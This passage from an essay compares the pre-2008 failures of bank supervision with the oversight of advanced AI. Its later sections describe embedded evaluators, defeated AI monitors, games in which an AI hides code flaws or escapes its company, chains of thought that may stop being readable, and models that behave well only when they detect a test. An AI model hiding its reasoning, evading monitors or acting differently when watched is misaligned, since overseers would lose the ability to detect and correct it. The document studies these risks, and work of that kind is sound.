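The firm's chief executive, Robert Rodriguez, described the call in a speech that June. House prices were already falling by then, which made the questions easier to think of. But the assumption could have been found earlier, since a few questions by telephone were enough to find it. Coval and colleagues concluded that the regulators who tied banks' capital requirements to credit ratings had shared the rating agencies' misunderstanding.

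Tranche arithmetic explains the heavy losses on CDOs better than it explains the panic. In the simulation, the senior tranche of an ordinary pool lost almost nothing even when the default rate doubled. Yet in 2007 investors also began avoiding ordinary triple-A mortgage securities and short-term debt backed by good assets.

### Debt that nobody examines

A pawnbroker who lends $100 against a watch needs to know only that it would sell for more than $100, not its exact value. The pawnbroker and the customer do not have to agree on a value, because the customer gets the watch back by repaying the loan. Holmström (2015) argued in *Understanding the role of debt in the financial system* that short-term lending between financial firms works on the same principle. In the repo market, for example, a firm borrows by selling securities and agreeing to buy them back, often the next day. The lender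 wants collateral that is clearly worth more than the loan, and before 2007 triple-A tranches of subprime securities seemed to qualify.

Ignorance is useful in such a market as long as everyone shares it. If a few traders could tell good securities from bad, the others would fear being left with the bad ones and would offer less or stop trading, a problem economists call adverse selection. Holmström gives the example of 19th-century American bank clearing houses, which normally published some figures on each member bank. In a panic they stopped publishing them and made the banks jointly responsible for one another's debts, so depositors had less reason to worry about which bank was weakest.

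Debt discourages investigation because its payoff has a ceiling. A lender who is owed D and holds collateral worth x receives whichever is smaller. Once x is safely above D, learning more about the collateral earns the lender nothing. *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (Dang, Gorton and Holmström, 2020) argues that the best collateral for such a debt is another debt, because it gives traders the least reason to look for private information. This is a possible reason, other than deception, for building securities out of other securities.

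An invented example shows how this calm can end. A security promises $100, but pays only $60 if the collateral behind it is bad. A buyer can spend $1 to find out. If p is the chance that the collateral is bad, the fair price is 100 − 40p dollars. Investigating lets the buyer avoid a bad purchase, so it is worth:

p × (100 − 40p − 60) = 40p(1 − p)

When p is 1 in 1,000, this comes to 4 cents and nobody spends the dollar. At 2 percent it is 78 cents, which is still too little. At 3 percent it is $1.16, so every buyer has a reason to investigate. The fair price is only 40 cents lower than it was at 2 percent, down from $99.20 to $98.80, but now all the buyers want to investigate at once. Few people can do that work, because hardly anyone paid analysts to study this kind of debt during the quiet years.

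Worse news also makes the security hard to borrow against. If the chance of a loss is 10 percent, the security is worth $96 on average. But a lender asked for $96 would investigate first, and the owner may want to prevent that. The most the owner can raise without giving the lender a reason to investigate is $70. At that price, the lender has a 10 percent chance of losing $10, so investigating would save $1 on average, which is what it costs. In the model of Dang and colleagues, traders respond to bad news this way, trading less than the debt is worth.

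In *Collateral Crises*, Gary Gorton and Guillermo Ordoñez explain how understanding can be lost slowly. If nobody checks collateral, what lenders once knew about it goes out of date. If a fifth of it changes in quality each year, then after ten years lenders have up-to-date knowledge of only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. They can no longer tell good collateral from bad, so firms with bad collateral can borrow too, and the economy grows. Gorton and Ordoñez call this an "ignorance credit boom". The paper's summary, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A good paper and model of (part of) the financial crisis* (2012), describes fragility building up as information decays, until a small shock suddenly gives people a reason to investigate. An ideal planner would collect more information than private lenders do, but would sometimes accept the risk of a crisis for the sake of the boom.

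This account comes closest to saying that understanding decayed over years and that people discovered the loss within weeks. Some of the price evidence supports it. Holmström reproduces a study by Perraudin and Wu that compared the prices of trades in double-A tranches of subprime home-equity loans, from August 2006 to January 2008, with the prices a statistical model predicted. Prices stayed close to the predictions until two Bear Stearns funds collapsed in the summer of 2007, then scattered widely, as if each trader were now making a separate guess. Index contracts on triple-A subprime tranches also traded close to full value until the funds failed.

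Holmström argued that a simpler explanation could account for a sudden fall in a security's price, but not for why prices scattered or why sales of new securities collapsed. In this explanation, investors can see only whether the security's value has fallen below some critical level. Its price would drop suddenly when the bad news got out, even if no trader knew more than another, but traders would agree on the new, lower price.

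The scatter is good evidence that traders began to disagree, but weaker evidence that their earlier ignorance had been sensible. Not investigating the securities would have been reasonable if it had taken a lot of time or money to do so, but the call to Fitch suggests that investors could have learned an important part of the answer easily. They probably did not ask because they thought the chance of trouble was closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 3 percent, and tranche arithmetic explains how they came to believe that. The two theories therefore fit together well, because the mistaken probability made the debt look safe and so left nobody with a reason to correct it.

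Neither theory excuses supervisors for knowing as little as the traders did. Traders who learn that a security is bad can profit at someone else's expense, which is why such knowledge disrupts the market. Supervisors don't trade and can keep their findings confidential. They could therefore have been well informed without ending the benefits of shared ignorance among traders, at least until they ordered a bank to raise capital and made traders suspicious.

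### Flaws too hard to compute

Examiners might also fail because the work is impossible in practice. Multiplying 7,019 by 5,683 takes a minute with pencil and paper, but someone given only the answer, 39,888,977, needs much longer to recover the two numbers. If the two numbers are hundreds of digits long, no existing computer could recover them in a reasonable time. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) shows that a seller of CDOs could hide bad assets behind a problem of this kind.

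In the paper's basic model, a bank sorts its assets into classes, such as loans to similar borrowers in one state. A few classes are "lemons", whose assets always default, and only the bank knows which. The bank puts the assets into many products, each of which pays a fixed sum unless too many of its assets default.

Suppose a product holds 100 assets from different classes, sound assets default half the time, lemons always default, and the product fails if more than 65 assets default. It fails about 0.1 percent of the time if it holds no lemons and about 45 percent of the time if it holds 30. A dishonest bank can therefore do a lot of harm by concentrating its lemons in some of its products.

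Buyers can see which classes went into which product, but they don't know which classes are lemons. They would have to search for a group of products that draws unusually often on the same group of classes. There are more than 500 billion billion ways to choose just 20 classes out of 100, so nobody can check every group. Computer scientists believe that no shortcut works when the market is large and the seller hides the pattern well. This belief is unproved, and it is a more specialized conjecture than P ≠ NP.

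The result depends on other strong assumptions. The seller must know exactly which assets are bad and must sell a great many products. The mathematics describes what happens as the market grows very large, so it is hard to say how much the effect would matter for the CDOs that banks sold. The products in the example also pay everything or nothing, whereas ordinary tranches lose value gradually. For ordinary tranches, Arora and colleagues found that hidden tampering would cost buyers less than the value of the bad assets.

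There is little evidence that this happened before 2008. A shorter version of the paper with the same title, *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2011), mentions the SEC's allegation that Goldman Sachs let an investor who was betting against a CDO named Abacus help choose its assets. Two banks lost almost $1 billion on it within months. But the alleged deception depended on concealing the investor's role from buyers, who would not have needed a powerful computer to understand it. The home purchases of securitization managers also suggest that most of them did not secretly know a crash was coming. Arora and colleagues thought that analysts who blamed faulty models for the crisis were probably right, but they were concerned that better models would not remove the danger.

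The theory would be hard to disprove from the historical record. In some versions of the model, buyers cannot find the tampering even after the losses, so a lack of evidence is what we would expect if the theory were right. However, the claim that tampering can stay hidden after the losses is the least certain part of the paper. In the simplest version, where every asset in a lemon class defaults, the losses reveal which classes were bad. For the harder versions, the paper proves the claim only under a somewhat different model.

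### Not knowing who is exposed to whom

A bank may understand its own securities perfectly and still not know whether its trading partners can pay. *Fire Sales in a Model of Complexity* (Caballero and Simsek, 2013) describes a model in which banks form a circle and each has lent to the next. One bank suffers an unexpected loss, but each bank knows only which bank it has lent to, not how the rest of the circle is arranged.

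Suppose there are 20 banks, and each can raise $1 billion in an emergency if it can sell its assets at a fair price. If the first bank loses $1.3 billion, it fails and leaves $300 million unpaid. Its lender absorbs that loss and survives. The other banks know that the damage cannot reach them, so they remain willing to buy whatever troubled banks are selling.

If the loss is $2.2 billion, the first two banks fail and a third has to absorb $200 million. That is a small sum, but each of the 18 remaining banks has to consider that it might be the third. They all hoard cash and try to sell assets, and prices collapse because no bank is left to buy. If the fall in prices reduces what each bank can raise to $700 million, three banks fail instead of two. At intermediate losses, from $1.4 billion to $2 billion, the banks stay calm if they expect asset prices to hold and panic if they expect them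 to fall.

If every bank had known who had lent to whom around the whole circle, the $2.2 billion loss would have ruined two banks and the rest would have kept buying. The ignorance that caused the panic had existed all along, but it did no harm while losses were small because each bank then needed to know only about its own borrower.

Caballero and Simsek assume that banks do not see the shock coming and that each prepares for the worst case, although they say that ordinary caution would produce similar results. Real banks can insure against a partner's failure with credit default swaps, but this is expensive and the seller may fail too, as AIG would have without the Fed's help. The circle is a simplification, but it matters less than it seems to, because a denser network spreads each loss over more lenders but also gives each bank more balance sheets to worry about.

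The record supports the general idea. In August and December 2007, Geithner spoke to the FOMC about unknown exposures of this kind. Bernanke told senators in April 2008 that a sudden failure of Bear Stearns could have cast doubt on some of its thousands of trading partners. Caballero and Simsek also point to the cost of insuring against the default of large banks, which rose in the second half of 2007 while the differences in that cost between banks shrank. This may mean that investors could not tell strong banks from weak ones, but the differences would also have shrunk if investors had correctly seen that all the banks faced the same danger.

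### Whether more staff or data would have helped

All these explanations are consistent with prices staying calm until the summer of 2007, so the calm does not help to choose between them. They differ in what a supervisor could have found out by asking questions.

| Explanation | Signs before the losses | More examiners | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tranche arithmetic | None in the default figures of good years; clear ones in the models' assumptions | Useful if they tested the assumptions | Useful from past housing slumps, misleading from boom years |
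| Debt that nobody examines | None in prices; a growing amount of unchecked collateral | Useful, since they do not trade | Useful in confidence; publishing it might start a panic |
| Hidden tampering | Perhaps none, even afterwards | Little use | Useful only against crude tampering |
| Unknown exposures | None in prices; the missing record of exposures | Little use if each studies one bank | Very useful |

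More examiners would not have helped much if they had gone on doing the same work. A larger team at Citigroup could have checked the bank's controls more thoroughly and still not asked what would happen if the default rate were 7.5 percent instead of 5. A few people who knew how to ask that question could have done more. The Fed already employed some who probably could have asked it, such as Michael Gibson, the economist who had written about CDOs in 2004.

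The kind of data matters just as much. Another five years of low subprime defaults would have made the analyst in the first example more confident without making them better informed. Figures from places where house prices had stopped rising, such as those the Center for Responsible Lending had analyzed, were far more useful. Coval and colleagues suggested that analysts include uncertainty about the default rate itself in their calculations. A rating agency that was 90 percent sure of a 3 percent rate, but allowed a 10 percent chance of 23 percent, would have arrived at the second row of the loan table without new data.

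Holmström doubted that more market transparency would have prevented the panic, since traders could already follow the subprime index and it gave no advance warning. He preferred higher capital requirements and regular stress tests, with less published about the results in bad times. His objection to publishing information does not apply to supervisors collecting it privately. In *The Information View of Financial Crises* (2020), Dang, Gorton and Holmström expect lenders in these markets to respond to trouble by lending less or demanding more collateral for each dollar. A supervisor who collected those terms from many lenders might have seen them tighten while prices still looked normal. But the warning might have been short, because some repo lenders to Lehman Brothers left their terms unchanged and then withdrew their money entirely.

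Arora and colleagues found that a buyer or supervisor with details of all of a seller's products could use fast methods to detect the cruder patterns of hidden tampering, for example by looking for pairs of products with too many asset classes in common. They also suggested that sellers could assign assets to products using random numbers from a trusted public authority, which would prevent the tampering.

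Data would have helped most with the network of exposures. In Caballero and Simsek's model, a bank that knows the positions of K other banks has no reason to panic until the loss exceeds K + 1 times what each bank can raise. If each bank can raise $1 billion and assets sell at fair prices, learning a second bank's positions raises that limit from $2 billion to $3 billion. A supervisor with a map of the whole circle could have told most of the 20 banks that they were safe, though this would have helped only if they believed it. The record of derivatives dealers' exposures that GAO proposed in 1994 could have started such a map. No agency could have replaced the map by hiring more examiners, because each could see only the firms it supervised.

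## What the record suggests about warning signs from advanced AI

Before 2007, supervisors had many warnings that lending was getting worse but very few that their own judgment of the banks was failing. People who oversee AI systems more capable than themselves could end up in the same position. A dangerous system might misbehave in small ways first, or it might produce work that looks good until its overseers can no longer tell good work from bad. The evidence so far suggests that overseers will probably get some warning that AI systems are misbehaving, but will learn that their oversight is weakening only if they test it.

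Overseers are already being warned of AI misbehavior. Reports of AI agents acting outside their instructions appeared every week or two from late August to mid-October 2026, according to a Ukrainian news article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The failures of subprime lenders after 1998 are a reason not to rely on such incidents as warnings, because the banking system survived those failures and officials could take that as proof that the damage was manageable.

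### Evaluators and bank examiners

Some people in the AI industry have compared oversight of AI to bank supervision. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes the passage to attack it.

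In October Anthropic gave this kind of access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Сизов reports that Anthropic likened them to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. This is a change from a year earlier, when METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed a case that Anthropic had written about the risk of sabotage by Claude models, using drafts and other material that Anthropic supplied.

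In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. By 2007, a similar gap had opened between many bank examiners and the banks they supervised. But closing the gap helps only as far as the company understands its own systems, and the banks that examiners relied on had often misjudged their own risks.

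METR cannot order Anthropic to change anything, so it is not a supervisor. Gyges argued that it also lacks the staff and independence to be a real check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The SEC's program for investment banks had a similar weakness, since firms could leave whenever they liked. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Legal authority would not solve the whole problem, because the New York Fed's examiners had it and their colleagues still described them as too deferential to the banks.

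METR has one advantage those examiners lacked, the ability to publish. The officials who criticized New York's Citigroup team in 2005 were writing for colleagues inside the Fed. Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

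Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its 2026 assessment, apart from free use of its models. But Anthropic is working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. A company that helps fund the field that will judge it is in roughly the same position as the banks that paid agencies to rate their CDOs.

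### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR has already checked Anthropic's claim about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The size of the speedup matters for oversight because faster progress leaves less time to understand each new model.

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. That evidence included a survey of Anthropic's own staff, which METR thought was too small and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR asked for more leading indicators, which would reveal a change earlier.

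In July a METR researcher tried to estimate the speed-up from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as useful as before and applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that AI coding tools had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and the estimate was for a researcher's output rather than a company's overall pace. Still, anyone could have done this calculation with published figures, much as Gallin had compared house prices with rents.

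In its next public risk report, in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version, available to METR, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to two.

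METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It is hard to know what a company will do when no disaster follows a warning. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects AI companies to change a threshold, or find some way to ignore it, if a model crosses it and seems harmless. Officials watching the credit gap were tempted to do the same, because most alarms about rare events are false.

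METR also made its own estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Its staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that an index combining scores from many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complicated work.

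METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR did list the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out. METR could challenge the company's account, but everyone else must rely on METR's. Secrecy was only part of the difficulty, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what it meant.

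Anthropic was also losing some of its ability to measure risk. Benzinga (2026) reported that it lowered its confidence in the August estimate because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate". Once models score near the top of a test, a better model scores about the same as its predecessor. The score then stays reassuringly steady while the risk changes, just as a manager who sells disaster insurance has a clean record until a disaster happens.

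A commentary on the same report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mentions that a gap in the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, went unnoticed inside the company for eleven months. An evaluator relying on Anthropic's description of its safeguards would have missed it too.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators employee-level access. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would start with narrower assignments.

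| Assessor | Main subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that existing tests missed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

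Many AI safety researchers thought this fell far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it.

He also quotes the terms that Apollo accepted. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to disclose a refusal essential to the agreement.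 Readers may not get the evidence, but they should at least learn that some is missing, which readers of a bank's published accounts in 2006 could not count on.

Transluce's assignment comes closest to the question that bank supervisors neglected, which was whether their assessments were accurate. Even the New York Fed's reviewers in 2005 had little basis for saying whether an examiner's memo was right. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's plan to investigate how well OpenAI's tests measure what they are supposed to measure. Transluce has six weeks for its assignment, while Apollo has a team of six for four months for its own.

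Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development, and that some of the worst dangers may come while a company uses a model internally.

Because each assessor examines a different subject, they could all miss a danger, just as agencies that each saw a mortgage at a different stage missed its risk. METR can partly make up for this because it works with more than one company. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning. Supervisors did not make a comparable study of large banks until the autumn of 2007, when the losses had begun. The AI companies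 still decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

### What happens as the gap in ability grows

To measure how well weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one model tried to defeat oversight and another tried to stop the first. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven. They compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by a public chatbot ranking.

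The last column below gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the system being overseen is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Role that gained more from greater ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret enemy in a group of players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw that another model hid in a program | Adversary | 10.0% |
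| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | Overseer | 9.4% |

The games were simple, the hidden flaws were often obvious to people, and role-playing an escaping AI is very different from escaping. The models were from about GPT-4o's generation, which newer systems have long surpassed. Even so, the results varied widely, which means that a good choice of task can matter as much as the overseer's ability.

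The estimates assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer would have a 400-point advantage against an equally able adversary, each extra point of general ability adds one point in either role, and the adversary is 400 points more able. Overseeing it directly works half the time. With one intermediate model, each step works 76 percent of the time, so both work about 58 percent of the time. With three intermediate models, the chance falls back to 52 percent because there are more steps that can fail.

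Oversight declined smoothly in this study, though partly because of how Engels and colleagues described it. If the adversary's rating in a game is d points higher than the overseer's, the chance of successful oversight is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

The overseer's chance of winning is 50 percent when the two are level, 36 percent when the adversary is 100 points ahead, 24 percent at 200 points and 9 percent at 400. The formula has no sudden drop, and neither do the study's fitted lines between general ability and skill at each game, which are straight except where skill levels off at the bottom or top. The study therefore cannot rule out a sharp failure with stronger models. Even a smooth curve can produce a sudden change when companies switch from one model to the next. An overseer who was level with the old model and is 200 points behind the new one goes from a 50 percent chance to 24 percent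 on the day of the switch.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a more hopeful experiment. Several weaker models restrained a stronger agent, and the system adjusted its caution as results came in. The target for harmful outcomes was 10 percent, and the actual rates were 9.7 percent on programming tasks and 10.9 percent in a collection of text-based games. But the main guarantee assumes that the overseers learn exactly how much harm each step did right after it happens, though the method can tolerate limited delays and errors. In many real settings, overseers learn the truth only occasionally or rely on another judge who may be wrong. Mortgage supervisors had this problem in an extreme form, since a bad loan could look fine as long as house prices kept rising.

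Spending more on oversight might not be enough. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives an example in which developers move nearly all of their AI labor from improving capability to improving oversight. Capability no longer explodes, but oversight still falls behind because oversight research gets harder so quickly. In this model, oversight eventually rises only tenfold for each hundredfold rise in capability. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether this ratio is a good measure of safety. The example suggests measuring how quickly oversight research becomes harder, as well as how much funding it receives.

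### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Overseers can search this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which is more direct evidence than bank examiners had.

In the summer of 2025, METR tested how much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning. It gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise have answered, then asked an automated monitor whether a model had used its clue. When a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for the monitor to tell, according to METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025). This suggests that complicated misbehavior is easier to catch than simple misbehavior.

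The result depends on the model needing to write out its reasoning. Better models may be able to do more without writing, so the next model might leave no readable trail on a task where the previous one did. The warning for that task would then disappear suddenly, even though the ability had grown gradually.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes another experiment, in which one model reviewed the actions of an agent that might be secretly pursuing a second task. The reviewer's accuracy depended on how strong it was compared with the agent.

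METR has also tested the monitors that companies use on their own AI agents. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that monitors able to read the researcher's notes would have detected the behavior almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors as the researcher did. That conclusion is reassuring only while models have to think in writing that monitors can read, so it would be an important warning sign if that writing became harder to read.

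In October 2026 METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a researcher from Redwood Research, had found new weaknesses there too.

### Planted cases and recognized tests

These exercises are possible because an AI company can stage misbehavior and see whether its monitors notice. An evaluator can also give a model the same task a thousand times and change one detail. Bank examiners could not plant a bad CDO in Citigroup's accounts to see whether their colleagues would spot it, or rerun 2006 with falling house prices.

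Planted cases are valuable because overseers otherwise see only the misbehavior they catch. Suppose a company's agents misbehave 100 times a month and its monitors catch 90 cases. If the monitors get worse and catch only 30, recorded misbehavior will fall by two-thirds even though the agents misbehave as often as before. If the company also plants 100 cases each month, it will see that the monitors now miss 70 of them. Planted cases let overseers count their mistakes, just as unconfirmed swap trades could be counted.

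The count covers only the kinds of planted misbehavior that people, or models they trust, can devise. A more capable system might do something they would not recognize as misbehavior, and monitors could miss it even if they caught every planted case.

Another weakness of testing the model itself is that the model may detect the test. Apollo lists this as one of the main limits of testing finished models, and says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, but misbehaves in 2 percent of all other runs. If it detects half of all tests, 10,000 test runs will turn up about 100 cases of misbehavior. If a later version detects 99 percent of them, the same tests will turn up about two cases, and the model will seem 50 times safer even though it behaves no better in real use.

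AI overseers also have less time than bank supervisors did. The average bank holding company in the New York district almost tripled in size from 2000 to 2007. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's measurements, estimates that the length of task AI models can complete, measured by how long it takes people, was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Bank assets and model abilities differ in kind, but the comparison gives some idea of how quickly an evaluator's knowledge could go out of date. Supervisors took almost two years to respond jointly to the swap backlog. In two years, the length of task a model can complete would grow about ninefold at the slower rate and a hundredfold at the faster one.
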